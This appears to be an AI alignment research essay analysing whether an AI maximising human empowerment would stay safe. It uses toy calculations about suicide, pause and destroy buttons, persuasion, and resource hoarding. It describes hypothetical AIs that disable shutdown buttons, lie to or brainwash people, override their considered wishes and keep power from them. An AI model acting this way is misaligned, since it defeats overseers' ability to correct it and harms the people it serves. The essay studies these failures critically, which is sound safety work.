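JenniferRM, a commenter on Cannell's essay, imagines spending 500 years climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, and then deciding to die. Cannell replies that an AI devoted to empowering this person would never want them to give up, but that by then they might be so powerful that the AI's wishes no longer mattered. An AI that empowered humanity as a whole might accept some suicides, because they would hardly lower humanity's total empowerment.

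The essay says that corrigibility, meaning that an AI lets people correct it, is not useful if human empowerment is already a sufficient goal. JenniferRM replies that anyone who has to overpower an AI or negotiate with it needs it to be corrigible. She would add a rule that the AI never acts on a person without their permission.

A later commenter considers suicide the clearest example of a wider problem, that people sometimes want to commit to a decision and its consequences even if this leaves them with less power. Other examples are tourists who shut themselves in a submarine deep in the ocean and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. The commenter nearly started a research project on human empowerment, and gives this problem as one reason they didn't.

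The protester roped to the tree is a weak example of a choice the AI would block. She loses the freedom to walk away, but she may gain influence over whether the forest survives, and an AI with a long horizon could recognise this and leave the rope alone. The submarine trip resembles the climb, since the AI would weigh a small risk of death against whatever the passengers learn. Of these cases, only the person who wants to die would give up all their power without gaining any.

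The commenter's worst case is somebody who wants to die, cannot, and feels worse and worse. An AI that maximised nothing but human power would count this suffering only if it reduced what the person could do. It would treat pain that kept them in bed, but it might refuse them a painkiller that made them drowsy.

### Bob and the cosmic ray

Cannell agrees that suicide is a critical case but thinks it supports his view. He is "somewhat confident" that any fully successful alignment technique would prevent suicide. His standard for success is coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought about it for longer. If an AI that followed this standard would prevent suicide, then an AI that maximises empowerment would match it in an important case.

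Cannell's first argument concerns Bob, who is happy until a cosmic ray causes a benign brain tumour that makes him suicidal. The earlier Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this, and Cannell holds that the earlier Bob's wish to live outweighs the later Bob's wish to die. The later Bob would probably also accept a cure. Cannell generalises that suicidal thinking comes from suffering, and that nearly everyone would rather stop suffering than die.

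This is convincing for Bob, and probably for most people in a sudden crisis. It does not cover JenniferRM's case, in which nobody is suffering or needs a cure. It also doesn't justify stopping someone whose suffering the AI cannot yet relieve. And giving priority to the earlier self can mean letting someone die. Suppose Bob, while healthy, asks doctors to let him die if he ever stops recognising his family, but later he has dementia and is content. By Cannell's rule, the earlier wish should prevail. An AI that maximises Bob's power would keep him alive in both cases, so it matches the ideal in the first case partly by luck.

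Cannell next imagines all possible versions of Bob. The suicidal versions prefer worlds without themselves, and the others prefer worlds in which they live. An ideal AI could satisfy both groups by making worlds with a happy Bob more common and worlds with a suicidal Bob rarer. This is a good argument for preventing depression, but it gives no reason to refuse the wish of a Bob who already wants to die, because he gains nothing from being rare.

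Cannell also expects agents to become more patient as they become more intelligent, which should bring their values closer to empowerment. But as the earlier calculation showed, patience moves the values of someone who wants to die further from empowerment, because a patient person who prefers a future without themselves cares more about that future.

His last argument is that most people are not suicidal and would prefer others not to be. He expects even weak preferences like these to prevail eventually as an ideal AI reconciled everyone's wishes over a long future, because most surviving future selves would not be suicidal. But this count leaves out the people who chose to die. By the same reasoning, a mildly disapproving majority could forbid almost anything that removes people from the count. The premise is also doubtful. Another commenter points out that euthanasia is legal in several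 countries and considers it the moral choice in certain situations.

Cannell makes a good case that an ideal AI would treat the causes of most suicidal wishes. An AI that only maximised a person's long-run power would also refuse every carefully considered request to die, but Cannell does not show that an ideal AI would do the same.

### Two orders in a row

Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to ask for confirmation before it carries out some orders, because the person may have given the order by mistake. If the result is irreversible, waiting also lets the person keep the choice for longer. But the AI should eventually obey, they expect, since otherwise the person could not attain the goal.

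They work this out for someone who wants either A or B and gives the wrong order with probability $\epsilon$. The AI promises to act once it has received the same order $k$ times in a row, which means one order and $k-1$ confirmations. If the answers in a round of $k$ differ, the round starts again. All $k$ answers are right with probability $(1-\epsilon)^k$ and all wrong with probability $\epsilon^k$, so a round fails with probability $q_k=1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k$. With the person's discount factor $\gamma_h$, their capability of getting what they want is

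$$C=\frac{\gamma_h^k(1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma_h^k q_k}.$$

The table gives the results for an error rate of 10 per cent and a discount factor of 0.99.

| Matching orders required | Average steps | Chance that the AI does the wrong thing | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10% | 0.891 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.2% | 0.964 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 0.14% | 0.958 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 0.015% | 0.941 |

It is best to require two orders, so the AI asks for one confirmation and then obeys. With a discount factor of 0.999, delay matters less and the AI asks for two confirmations, while at 0.9 it obeys at once. A higher error rate justifies more confirmations only up to a point. With a discount factor of 0.99, the AI asks for two if the person errs 30 per cent of the time, but none if they err half the time, because their answers then contain no information about what they want.

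A 1.2 per cent chance of error may be acceptable for an ordinary purchase but not for switching off someone's life support. The example also treats mistakes as independent. Someone in a depressive episode might give the same answer ten times in an hour and a different one a month later. The AI would have to space its questions far apart to detect that, but it has no reason to under a calculation that assumes the person wants the same thing throughout.

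### When asking becomes refusing

A confirmation rule keeps the person's capability of getting the irreversible result high, while a veto reduces it to zero. The AI in the example is never close to choosing a veto because Heitzig and Potham set its own discount factor to 0, so it considers only the person's power when it makes the promise. Such an AI would grant even a request to die after one confirmation.

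The result changes if the AI also values later power. Suppose a person has eight rooms as goals, and the AI could offer a ninth goal, a peaceful death at a time of their choice. The offer adds $\log_2 9-\log_2 8$, or about 0.17 bits. If the person accepts it, they lose 3 bits in every later period, which adds up to 297 bits at a discount factor of 0.99. As with the option to spend half one's wealth, the AI gains by making the offer only if the person is unlikely to use it, which here means a chance below about one in 1,750. If the person were certain to accept, the AI would gain only if its discount factor were below about 0.05.

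Heitzig and Potham reach a similar conclusion about means of self-harm, though without formal analysis. They expect an AI that cares about people's future power to weigh the temporary gain from having such means against the possible loss from using them. It would provide them only if it believed the person would most probably not harm themselves. This seems sensible for someone who wants a kitchen knife or a bottle of painkillers, but the same rule applies to both a passing crisis and a decision that somebody has considered for years. The AI would be strictest with people whose wish to harm themselves it was most certain would last.

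The confirmation example also depends on the AI's promise. Once a person has given an order, the power they had from being able to give it is in the past, and obeying only removes options. If the AI expects to obey tomorrow, waiting today scores better because the person keeps the choice for one more day. The same is true the next day, so an AI that could not bind itself might keep asking indefinitely. But being able to make promises is not enough. Heitzig and Potham prove that, under certain conditions, the AI does best to promise whatever it would have done anyway, because people can plan better when they know how it will behave. An AI that would have refused would therefore announce its refusal in advance.

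### One death among many people

An AI that maximises Heitzig and Potham's measure of combined power, $P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$, tries to keep the sum small. If the inequality parameter $\xi$ is 1, a person with 3 bits adds 1/8 to the sum and a person with 0 bits adds 1. Gains for up to $2^{\xi}-1$ others cannot make up for one person's fall from 1 bit to 0, because the whole group adds at most 1 to the sum before the fall, and afterwards that person alone adds 1, however much the others gain.

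The same reasoning works if everyone starts with $I$ bits, and the limit becomes $2^{\xi I}-1$ others. With $\xi=1$, the limit is seven others if everyone starts with 3 bits and more than eight billion if everyone starts with 33. The rule thus protects individuals better in a powerful population than in a weak one. It only prevents the AI from sacrificing a person to give others more power. The AI would still let one person die to save two others, since two deaths add more to the sum than one.

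Although the formula gives extra weight to the least powerful, an AI that could save only one of two people would save the more powerful one. If one has 3 bits and the other 1 bit, saving the first gives a sum of 1.125 and saving the second gives 1.5, and the AI prefers the lower sum. No value of $\xi$ reverses this, because the person who dies adds 1 in either case and the more powerful survivor adds less. The AI would therefore save a healthy person over a severely disabled one, unless it expected to give the disabled person as much power later.

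Heitzig and Potham also expect the AI to be even more reluctant to give people the means to harm others than the means to harm themselves, because its objective penalises inequality. The formula alone hardly supports this. If two people have 3 bits each and one dies, the sum is 1.125 whoever caused the death. Better reasons would be that one weapon can kill many people, and that the danger of attack lowers everyone else's power even before anyone uses the weapon.

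With eight billion people at 3 bits each, the sum is a billion, and one death lowers $P$ by about a billionth of a bit. Cannell remarks that some suicides would hardly lower humanity's total power, which is true of this formula too, but a drowning would lower the total by just as little. Heitzig and Potham's AI chooses between two actions with odds of $2^{\beta_r\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in score and $\beta_r$ sets how strictly it maximises. With a $\beta_r$ of 10, it would be almost as likely to let a stranger drown as to save them, even if saving them left no one else worse off. To save them 99 times out of 100, it would need a $\beta_r$ of about five billion.

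### Who is on the list

Heitzig and Potham assume a fixed set of people. If the number of people can vary, how the AI adds up power determines whether its objective favours more people or fewer. The table assumes everyone has 3 bits of power and $\xi$ is 1.

| People | Heitzig and Potham's $P$ (bits) | Plain sum (bits) | Average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 9 | 3 |
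| 8 | 0 | 24 | 3 |
| 8 billion | −29.9 | 24 billion | 3 |

One of the axioms requires that adding a person with infinite power leave $P$ unchanged, so adding anyone with less power lowers it. A plain sum rewards every addition, even at the expense of those already there. It would rank 50 billion people with half a bit each above eight billion with 3 bits each.

Somebody must therefore decide whom the formula counts. If it counts everyone alive when the AI starts, and continues to count them after death, the AI has reason to keep them all alive. But a child born the following year would matter only through its effect on the people already counted. If the formula instead counts whoever is alive at each moment, a death removes a term from the sum and raises $P$. For example, when one of two people with 3 bits each dies, $P$ rises from 2 to 3, and if nobody is left alive, $P$ is infinite.

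If the sum included everyone who could ever live, the AI would have the opposite incentive. Each person not yet born would add 1 to the sum, as each dead person does, so any birth into a life with some power would improve the score. Two people with 1 bit of power each would score better than one person with 3 bits and another who was never born.

Heitzig and Potham leave these matters open. They say that problems of population ethics and of who counts as human are likely to arise in very large settings, much as they do in welfare theory.

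Cannell writes that an AI empowering a narrowly defined group of specific humans may seek to end reproduction, which uses far more resources than sex does. This reasoning would apply if the AI's target were a list of people alive today, although he also notes that children can help their parents live longer. He expects the tendency not to hold if the target is humanity in general, but he still finds it plausible that the AI would want people to move their minds to computers and reduce the biological population. He sees this as continuing what much of educated, wealthy society is already doing.

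Asked whether the AI might also empower animals, aliens, dead humans or fictional beings, he answers "maybe yes", depending on how broadly it recognises agents. He thinks broader definitions of an agent are probably more robust in the long term. But if the AI counted animals and maximised a plain sum of empowerment, it could raise its score most efficiently by breeding whichever species gave the most bits of empowerment per unit of food.

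## Whether the AI would reshape surroundings and people

An AI that kept people alive for centuries would also have centuries to rearrange their surroundings. What it built would depend on which effects of a person's actions the empowerment formula counts.

### Five hundred bits on a screen

Under the original definition, empowerment counts only what people can sense, so an AI could raise it by feeding their own actions back to them. Besides the mirror mentioned earlier, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* gives the example of an echo command, which repeats whatever an agent types in a text-only world. With 32 keys, each keystroke carries 5 bits, so somebody who types 100 characters and sees them on a screen has 500 bits of empowerment. Someone choosing freely among eight rooms would need 167 choices to match that. Cannell adds that people find mirrors unusually fascinating, especially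 in virtual reality, so they might not object.

His remedy of measuring effects on the state of the world works for the mirror, because raising an arm already changes that state and the reflection adds no further outcome. It works less well for the echo. Channel capacity depends on the state at the end of the horizon, when many earlier actions have left no trace. If the screen shows only the latest character, typing 100 characters yields 5 bits. If a computer saves them to a file, typing them yields 500 bits again, even if nobody opens the file. The AI would therefore have a reason to fill people's surroundings with recording devices.

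Channel capacity also counts outcomes that people have no way of finding. Cannell points out that anyone could, in principle, type a short sequence of characters that would give them billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Nobody can work out the sequence, but the formula still counts the money as within their reach. He would count only the states that people could probably reach, given a realistic model of how they think. He isn't very worried about this problem, because any powerful AI has to solve it when estimating its own power.

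But an AI that overrates its own abilities has a reason to correct the mistake, because its plans fail. Overrating people's abilities raises its score, and its plans work as well as before. A superhuman AI would probably model people accurately anyway, but its designers would have to make sure that the objective used that model.

### A box that decides the fate of the universe

A commenter on Cannell's essay gives an extreme example of this problem, in which the AI forces a person to sit in front of a box that encrypts their actions, and the encrypted output determines the fate of the universe. Encryption turns each action into a different output by a secret rule, so the person controls everything without knowing what any action does.

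Suppose the box accepts 20 bits and each of the 1,048,576 possible inputs leads to a different outcome. Its channel capacity is then 20 bits. A helper that can bring about any of 1,000 outcomes on request gives the person only about 10 bits. It scores lower partly because it understands that "Open the door, please" and "Could you open the door?" are the same request, so the second phrasing adds no capacity. An AI that maximised channel capacity would gain by making the two sentences do different things.

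The goal-attainment power that Heitzig and Potham propose reverses the order. Somebody who doesn't know the rule has a chance of $2^{-20}$ of getting any particular outcome. With a reliability parameter $\zeta$ of 2, their power is

$$\log_2\big(2^{20}\times(2^{-20})^2\big)=-20.$$

| Measure (bits) | Encryption box | Helper with 1,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | 20 | 9.97 |
| Effective empowerment, single term, all options used equally often | 20 | 9.97 |
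| Goal-attainment power, present state not a goal | −20 | 9.97 |
| Goal-attainment power, present state also a goal | 0.00 | 9.97 |
| Goal-attainment power, AI assumes the person knows the rule | 20 | 9.97 |

The last row shows that the improvement comes from the model of the person. An AI that assumed people always choose perfectly would build the box under this measure too.

Even with an accurate model, the AI could still choose the box. Suppose the person learns enough about the box to get the outcome they want 3.1 per cent of the time. Each of the million or so goals then adds about 0.00096 to the sum, which makes the person's power slightly higher than with the helper. The AI would choose the box even though it produces the wrong outcome about 97 times out of 100, because the small chances of reaching a million goals add up to more than the certainty of reaching any of a thousand. Designers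 would have to raise $\zeta$ to about 10 for the AI to reject a box that works less than half the time.

The commenter also objects that people may prefer to limit their own power, either so that others have some or so that they can't destroy the sun with a typo. Someone who knows the rule but gets each bit of the code wrong 1 per cent of the time would enter a faulty code in 18 per cent of attempts. This lowers their goal-attainment power only from 20 bits to 19.4, because all failed attempts count the same, however much harm they do. An AI that also maximised people's later power would have a reason to protect the sun, since people can do little without it. It would still have no reason to prevent a disaster that left people with as many options as before.

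### Free to do anything, with no wish to

The AI could also change the person. Charlie Steiner thinks that it would try to persuade him to want power for its own sake, or rewrite him so that he did, and that he would end up the same whether he had started as a human, a sadist or a paperclip-maximising machine.

People's wishes don't appear in the formula for channel capacity, so changing them affects the score only through what people do next. In the earlier example, the option to spend half one's wealth added 1 bit, and using it lost 9 bits at a discount factor of 0.9. If the person has a 50% chance of using the option, offering it lowers the score by 3.5 bits on average, so the AI would withhold it. If the AI can offer the option and also remove the person's wish to use it, the score rises by the full bit. The AI's best plan is then to leave every option open and make sure people never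 want to use the ones that would lower the score.

Cannell replies that the AI has no incentive to change anybody's long-term aims, because gaining power serves nearly all of them. He concedes that it may have an incentive to change a person's discount rate to match its own. Such a change would affect almost everything the person does. Someone with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 will put off a holiday for a year only if waiting makes it at least 11 per cent better. At 0.999, an improvement of 0.1 per cent is enough, so they may put it off every year.

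He also expects the AI to keep fun, or provide an improved version, because much of what people enjoy gives them power or teaches them to use it. Steiner compares this to AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to derive human values from a drive to find surprising ways of compressing data. Music is compressible, but an AI that optimised for compressibility would not produce music. Similarly, friendship gives people more power than loneliness does, but something else may give them more.

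In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes imagines a system of automatically enforced contracts that coordinates people better than trust and friendship do. An AI could install this system and remove people's feelings of trust and friendship, which might give people more power. Byrnes would still consider this bad. Cannell answers that the AI would probably keep the feelings, because it would also have a learned model of people's short-term values, control over how it discounts the future, and a conservative idea of what counts as humanity. These additions are sensible, but if friendship would survive because of them, maximising empowerment alone would not protect it.

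An AI that maximised goal-attainment power would gain nothing by replacing one human goal with another if it gave every possible goal a fixed weight when predicting behaviour. It would still gain from changing how people pursue their goals, for example by making them more careful or more obedient to good advice.

### A gift or a brainwashing

In a comment on Cannell's essay, Byrnes describes two things an AI could do on a Monday. It could gather resources to give to a person on Tuesday, which would be good. Or it could brainwash the person into being hungrier for power, so that they acquire resources more effectively for the rest of their life. Byrnes doesn't see how the empowerment formula would rank the first option higher.

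Suppose again that power is $\log_2$ of wealth, and that the gift doubles the person's wealth once. This adds 1 bit of power in every later period, or 99 bits in total at a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose the brainwashing only raises the growth of their wealth from 10 to 11 per cent per period. This adds 0.013 bits after one period, 0.026 after two, and so on, for a discounted total of 129 bits. A patient AI would therefore choose the brainwashing. At a discount factor of 0.9, the AI would choose the gift, because it adds 9 bits and the brainwashing only 1.2.

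Cannell answers that an AI more capable than people would do better to earn the money itself than to turn them into better earners. This is a good answer if the extra growth comes from harder work, but not if it comes from spending less, because even the best investor has less to invest when the owner keeps withdrawing money. The AI could also earn the money and change people's habits, since a conversation would take it almost no effort.

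Cannell accepts part of this, writing that using clever words to influence people towards greater future power "seems like fairly low hanging fruit". He also expects that people's minds could eventually limit their power, and that the AI would then try to change their minds to remove that limit. He thinks such changes would probably be in people's long-term interest, but this relies on his claim that power and values converge. The changes would affect exactly the people for whom that claim fails, such as those who want to give up some of their power permanently.

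### Ninety traits out of a hundred

Cannell's main safeguard is that the AI has to recognise a person in the futures it predicts in order to maximise that person's future power, so it can't turn them into somebody else. JenniferRM worries that people might end up "half-preserved and horrifically mutilated". Cannell replies that this would be a failure to recognise the future self, which every AI design has to avoid. He writes elsewhere that without a strict enough standard of identity, an AI could absorb people into itself and count its own power as theirs.

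Steiner objects that the AI would treat his identity only as a constraint, and would search for whatever has the most control while still passing as him.

Suppose the AI tracks 100 of a person's traits and treats anyone with at least 90 of them as the same person. Ordinary life might change any ten, but the AI would change the ten that limit the person's power most, perhaps including a love of long dinners and a refusal to move away from their parents. The AI would still count the result as the same person, even though they had lost much of what they cared about.

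The result also depends on which version of the person the AI treats as the original. If it compares each year's person with last year's, it can replace all 100 traits in ten years and still pass the test every year. If it always compares them with the person it first met, it can't replace more than ten traits, but the person can't change more than that either. A woman of fifty may share few traits with the five-year-old she was. If the AI no longer recognised her, it would count her power as zero, so it would have as much reason to stop a child from growing up as to stop her from dying.

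A better rule might allow the changes a person would have gone through without the AI. The AI would then have to predict what the person's life would have been like without it, which is difficult once it has influenced their school, work and friends. JenniferRM's rule that the AI should never act on people without their permission would prevent forced changes. But an AI that is good at persuasion could get permission for almost anything, unless the rule also covered persuasion.

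### Minds on computers

Identity matters most for uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. Cannell expects that an AI maximising human power would support uploading and keep upgrading the uploaded minds, whereas an AI seeking power for itself probably would not.

The AI's incentive to reshape people is strong under several measures. Suppose an uploaded mind thinks and acts a thousand times faster than a person. If a person types one character per second, at 5 bits each, the upload produces 5,000 bits per second, all of which count towards channel capacity if a recorder captures them. Under goal-attainment power, the upload could attain a goal that used to take 100 steps in a tenth of a step, which raises the goal's contribution from 0.13 to 0.998 at a discount factor of 0.99 and $\zeta=2$. This increase assumes that the AI measures delay by an outside clock, because the goal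 would be as far away as before by the upload's own clock.

The AI would also have to decide whether the upload is still the same person. If it wrongly decided so, it could end a life and record a large gain in power. If it wrongly decided otherwise, it would treat uploading as death and prevent people from doing it. Cannell acknowledges that people disagree about this, so whoever sets the standard for recognising a person would settle the question for everyone.

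Byrnes thinks uploading would also give the AI its best opportunity to remove people's desires for everything except power. Cannell doubts the AI would do this unless it had no model of people's short-term values and too loose an idea of humanity. Byrnes adds that a motive to remove those desires might not affect the AI's behaviour until uploading, long after its designers had lost the chance to correct it.

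### A lie about the neighbours

Changing what people believe requires no new technology. Beliefs affect goal-attainment power because that power depends on how people behave, and Heitzig and Potham's model of human behaviour can include people's expectations of one another.

Suppose two neighbours each have nine possible goals. Eight are things to do in their own garden, and the ninth is to wreck the other's. The AI treats all nine as equally likely, so each garden has a one-in-nine chance of being wrecked. With $\zeta=2$ and no delay, each neighbour's power is

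$$\log_2\big(8\times(8/9)^2+1\big)\approx 2.87 \text{ bits}.$$

Now the AI falsely convinces each of them that the other would take terrible revenge, so neither dares to wreck anything. They lose one goal but can be certain of achieving the other eight, so their power rises to 3 bits.

A fence would have the same effect without a lie. The formula gives both the same score, so the AI would have no reason to prefer the fence, and lying may take fewer resources.

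The result changes if the neighbours have a tenth possible goal, such as a tree house that they can build only together. Their power is then 3.05 bits without the lie but still 3 bits with it, because the lie makes them too afraid of each other to cooperate. A single goal that requires trust is enough here to make the lie a bad plan. Designers could also list knowing the truth about one's neighbours as a goal. But they would have to think of such goals in advance, or the AI would have to find them in its data about what people want.

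### The doctor who looks first

People who never changed their minds would be safe from such lies, but they couldn't learn anything. David Abel, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and his co-authors call the capacity to adapt "plasticity". Hadi's write-up of one of Abel's talks, *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, defines it as the information that flows from an agent's observations to its later actions, which is the reverse of empowerment. A violinist playing with a pianist and a guitarist has empowerment if her notes affect what they play, and plasticity if she listens and responds.

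Abel and his co-authors prove that the sum of the two has an upper limit for any agent, in any environment and over any period. The limit depends on the number of possible actions and observations and on the length of the period. An agent far below the limit can increase both at once, so the two conflict only near it.

A doctor with eight drugs, one for each of eight equally common diseases, can reach the limit with a single prescription, which carries at most 3 bits. If she examines the patient and always prescribes the right drug, her action depends entirely on what she has seen, so she has 3 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. She has 3 bits of empowerment and no plasticity if she ignores the patient and prescribes at random, provided each drug has its own visible effect. An AI that maximised her empowerment in this sense would prefer her to prescribe without examining the patient.

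This version of empowerment, like effective empowerment, depends on what the agent actually does, but channel capacity doesn't, so examining the patient doesn't lower the doctor's channel capacity. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that an AI maximising channel capacity would make people closed-minded. Goal-attainment power is higher when the doctor examines the patient. If the goal is to cure the patient, the careful doctor always succeeds, while the one who acts at random succeeds an eighth of the time.

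In the discussion that Hadi records, the psychologist Alison Gopnik describes a caregiver as someone who tries to maximise another agent's empowerment over a long period. Children begin with high plasticity and little empowerment, and the balance gradually reverses. An AI with a long horizon would have reason to allow a long childhood, because learning gives people more power later. It might have less reason to keep adults open to new ideas, especially if changing their minds could lead them to spend what they had saved.

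Designers could add a reward for plasticity to protect this openness. But people's observations include the AI's own messages, so somebody who obeyed every message from the AI would have very high plasticity. When William James described plasticity in the 1890s, he also required a structure "strong enough not to yield all at once", which the new definition leaves out.

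## Whether the AI would gather power for itself and accept being switched off

An AI that people obey has power over them, but a human-empowerment objective contains no term for the AI's own power, so the AI would value that power only as a means to empowering people. It would have instrumental reasons to acquire tools and knowledge, which would help it empower people more, and to avoid being switched off, which would stop it from empowering them at all. The power-seeking theorems don't establish how strongly an AI with a particular objective would pursue such goals, but Heitzig and Potham expect an AI with their objective to "protect its own existence and functionality".

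### Three bits now or six bits later

Suppose a person is behind locked doors and has 0 bits of power. The helper can unlock doors now and give the person 3 bits, or it can build better tools first and then give 6 bits. If it maximises the sum of discounted bits, with a discount factor of 0.99 per period, it will build the tools first as long as this takes no more than 68 periods. If it can then double the number of bits again in the same amount of time, it will make the same choice, so the person stays locked in until the improvements slow down.

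Cannell expects something similar. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he writes that the AI would probably do best to focus on improving itself at first, because an AI surpassing people more or less implies that investment in its thinking brings high returns.

The formula that Heitzig and Potham propose makes the AI much less willing to neglect people while it builds its tools. The formula applies a penalty of $2^{-\text{power}}$ per period, so the AI would leave the person locked in for at most 11 periods to reach 6 bits. It would do better still by unlocking the doors first and building its tools while the person uses the rooms. The formula changes the order in which the AI does things, but the AI still has a reason to build the tools.

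### Telling a helper from a hoarder

In the same essay, Cannell says an altruistic AI would also seek power for itself at first. He expects the plans of altruistic and selfish AIs to look very similar initially and diverge later, depending on how far ahead the AIs plan. He calls this probably bad news, because people could hardly tell from an AI's words or actions whether it was altruistic. He suggests examining the AI's internal workings, proving things about its design, and testing it in a sandboxed simulation where the plans diverge sooner.

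Early generosity would be weak evidence about whether the AI is selfish, because a selfish AI that wanted people to trust it would also unlock the doors if it lost little by doing so. A better test is whether the AI gives up power it could have kept, and a simulation would have to run long enough to include that choice. An AI that doubles its abilities every 60 periods, and benefits from ten doublings, may have no reason to give anything up for 600 periods.

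Having several AIs might help people less than it seems. Cannell thinks that even two AIs with identical goals would each start by building its own power, because each acts on its own model of the world. But AIs built to empower humanity could later merge these models, and perhaps prove to each other cryptographically that their goals match. They would then coordinate better than people can. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that in a world with many competing AIs, people could ally with some of them against others. People would lose that option if the AIs trusted one another completely.

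### Who fetches the book

Cannell reassures readers that the altruistic AI would eventually hand over its power. He thinks one of the most plausible outcomes is that, once people have moved their minds to computers, the AI gives them all its computing resources because this empowers them most. It would then have no reason to exist. He adds that the AI might first want to influence the design of these posthumans in ways people would dislike.

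Suppose people's power is $\log_2(R \times S)$, where $R is the amount of resources working for them and $S$ is the skill of whoever manages those resources. If the AI is a thousand times more skilled than people, giving them control of all the resources would reduce their power by about 10 bits in every later period. An AI with this objective would therefore keep the resources until people were nearly as capable as it was, and would never hand them over if people never wanted to change that much.

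Cannell also argues that an AI seeking someone's empowerment would give them power over itself. JenniferRM objects that people shouldn't have to negotiate with the AI, and he replies that its goal is to give people more options. His reply holds for many requests. If the AI fetches any book a person asks for, every book counts towards their goal-attainment power, so the AI has a reason to obey.

But a book that the AI fetches on request counts exactly as much towards people's power as one on a shelf within reach. If people find the right book themselves 90 per cent of the time and the AI finds it 99 per cent of the time, routing every request through the AI adds about 0.28 bits to their power (with a reliability parameter $\zeta$ of 2). The AI would then have a reason to keep handling the requests. People could use its power for as long as it served them, which is different from having that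 power themselves.

### Two buttons

A request to stop is harder for the AI to grant than other requests, because it can't carry out any of the others while it is stopped. Heitzig and Potham analyse this with a robot that has a pause button and a destroy button. One person has $y$ bits of power while the robot helps and only $x$ bits without it. The robot decides which buttons work. Each working button adds 1 bit, because the person might want to decide whether the robot is running or whether it still exists. A paused robot can start again, but destroying it leaves the person with $x$ bits forever and buttons that no longer do anything.

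The robot expects the person to pause it with probability $p$ in each period and to destroy it with probability $q$. Heitzig and Potham conclude that it will usually disable the destroy button, but will leave the pause button working unless $p$, $q$ or its own contribution $y-x$ is too large. In their numerical example, the person has $y=100$ bits with the robot and $x=90$ without it, and the discount factor is 0.99. The robot then allows pausing if $p$ is below about 1/11, and disables the destroy button unless destruction is very unlikely.

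The derivation appears to contain a mistake. It uses a power of $y$, such as $1/y$, for the penalty in each period, but the paper's definitions give a power of 2, such as $2^{-y}$. One of the paper's axioms requires the robot's ranking of plans to stay the same if every power value falls by the same number of bits, and $1/y$ violates that axiom. If the person had 20 bits with the robot and 10 without, the limit would be 1/18 instead of 1/11, although the robot still contributes 10 bits.

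With $2^{-y}$ the calculation is short. If the pause button is disabled, the penalty is $2^{-y}$ in every period. If it works, the penalty is $2^{-(y+1)}$ while the robot runs and $2^{-(x+1)}$ while it is paused. Writing $d$ for the contribution $y-x$ and $\gamma$ for the robot's discount factor, the working button gives the better total if

$$p<\frac{1}{\gamma\,(2^{d}-1)}.$$

The same method gives a limit for the destroy button. The table uses a discount factor of 0.99 and inequality parameters that multiply to 1. Its last column assumes that the person never uses the pause button.

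| Robot's contribution (bits) | Highest chance of a pause per period | Highest chance of destruction per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 in 200 |
| 1 | any | 1 in 590 |
| 3 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400,000 |

In the case Heitzig and Potham simulated, the robot contributes 10 bits, so the limit for pausing falls from one in 11 to about one in 1,000. The robot still tolerates pausing far better than destruction, so their qualitative conclusion holds. But its tolerance falls much faster as it becomes more useful, because each additional bit roughly halves the limit. A superhuman optimiser might contribute far more than 10 bits.

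The first row is odd because a robot that contributes nothing still disables the destroy button if the person is likely to use it. It does so because destroying the robot removes the choice of whether to pause or destroy it. This result and the robot's tolerance of pausing both depend on the model counting whether the robot is running among the person's possible goals. Otherwise, a working pause button would add nothing, and a robot with anything to contribute would disable it at the slightest chance of use.

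The derivation also assumes that whether the robot is paused is settled anew each period, so a typical pause lasts little more than one period. The result is much the same for longer pauses if the limit applies to the share of time the robot spends paused. A very patient robot that contributes $d$ bits accepts a share below $1/(2^d-1)$, which is about 52 days a year for 3 bits and eight and a half hours a year for 10 bits.

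These limits depend on the robot's own estimate of its usefulness. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper notes that a robot that considers itself very empowering "might even disable the pause button". A robot that overestimates its contribution by 1 bit allows about half as many pauses as it should. It also resists pausing most when people most want to pause it, as with the earlier option to spend half one's wealth.

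The example leaves out that people mostly press a pause button when something has gone wrong. Its robot always contributes the same amount, and the person presses the button at random. If people paused the robot only when it had stopped being useful, they would lose nothing by pausing it, and a robot that knew this would always allow it. The robot would have to believe that it can make mistakes and that people sometimes notice them first. A superhuman optimiser with a better world model than anyone else's may rarely have good reason to believe that people have noticed a mistake before it has.

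Heitzig and Potham say that corrigibility emerges from their objective, so designers need not impose it separately. The button example supports this for an assistant with modest abilities, but it suggests that a very capable one has less incentive to allow correction as the consequences of an uncorrected mistake grow.

### Out of practice

A robot's contribution can also grow because people become less capable without it. Someone who has asked a robot librarian for every book for ten years may no longer know how the shelves are arranged. That would reduce their power without the robot while leaving their power with it unchanged.

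Heitzig and Potham cite several works arguing that automated decision-making can gradually disempower people, including *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). Bales mentions a related possibility, that AI could make the world so complex that people struggle to understand or influence it. In both cases, people can lose power without an AI seizing it. For example, they can hand over one task after another because the AI does each one better.

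An AI that maximises human power should oppose people becoming dependent on it, since dependence reduces their power, but it has a reason to do so only if it expects that it might stop running. Otherwise, what people could do without it has no effect on its score. Heitzig and Potham accept that reducing dependence would require a change to their objective, and suggest making the AI plan for its own failure.

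A working pause button has some of the same effect. Suppose a person has 7 bits of power alone and 10 with the robot. Staying in practice takes time and lowers their power by half a bit while the robot runs, but if they stop practising, their power without the robot falls to 4 bits. A robot that might be paused therefore has a reason to keep them in practice. With a discount factor of 0.99, it maintains both their practice and the pause button if the chance of a pause is between about 0.7 and 9 per cent. If pauses are rarer, it leaves the button working but lets the practice lapse, because practising would reduce the person's power more than it would preserve it. If pauses are more frequent, it disables the button and lets the practice lapse.

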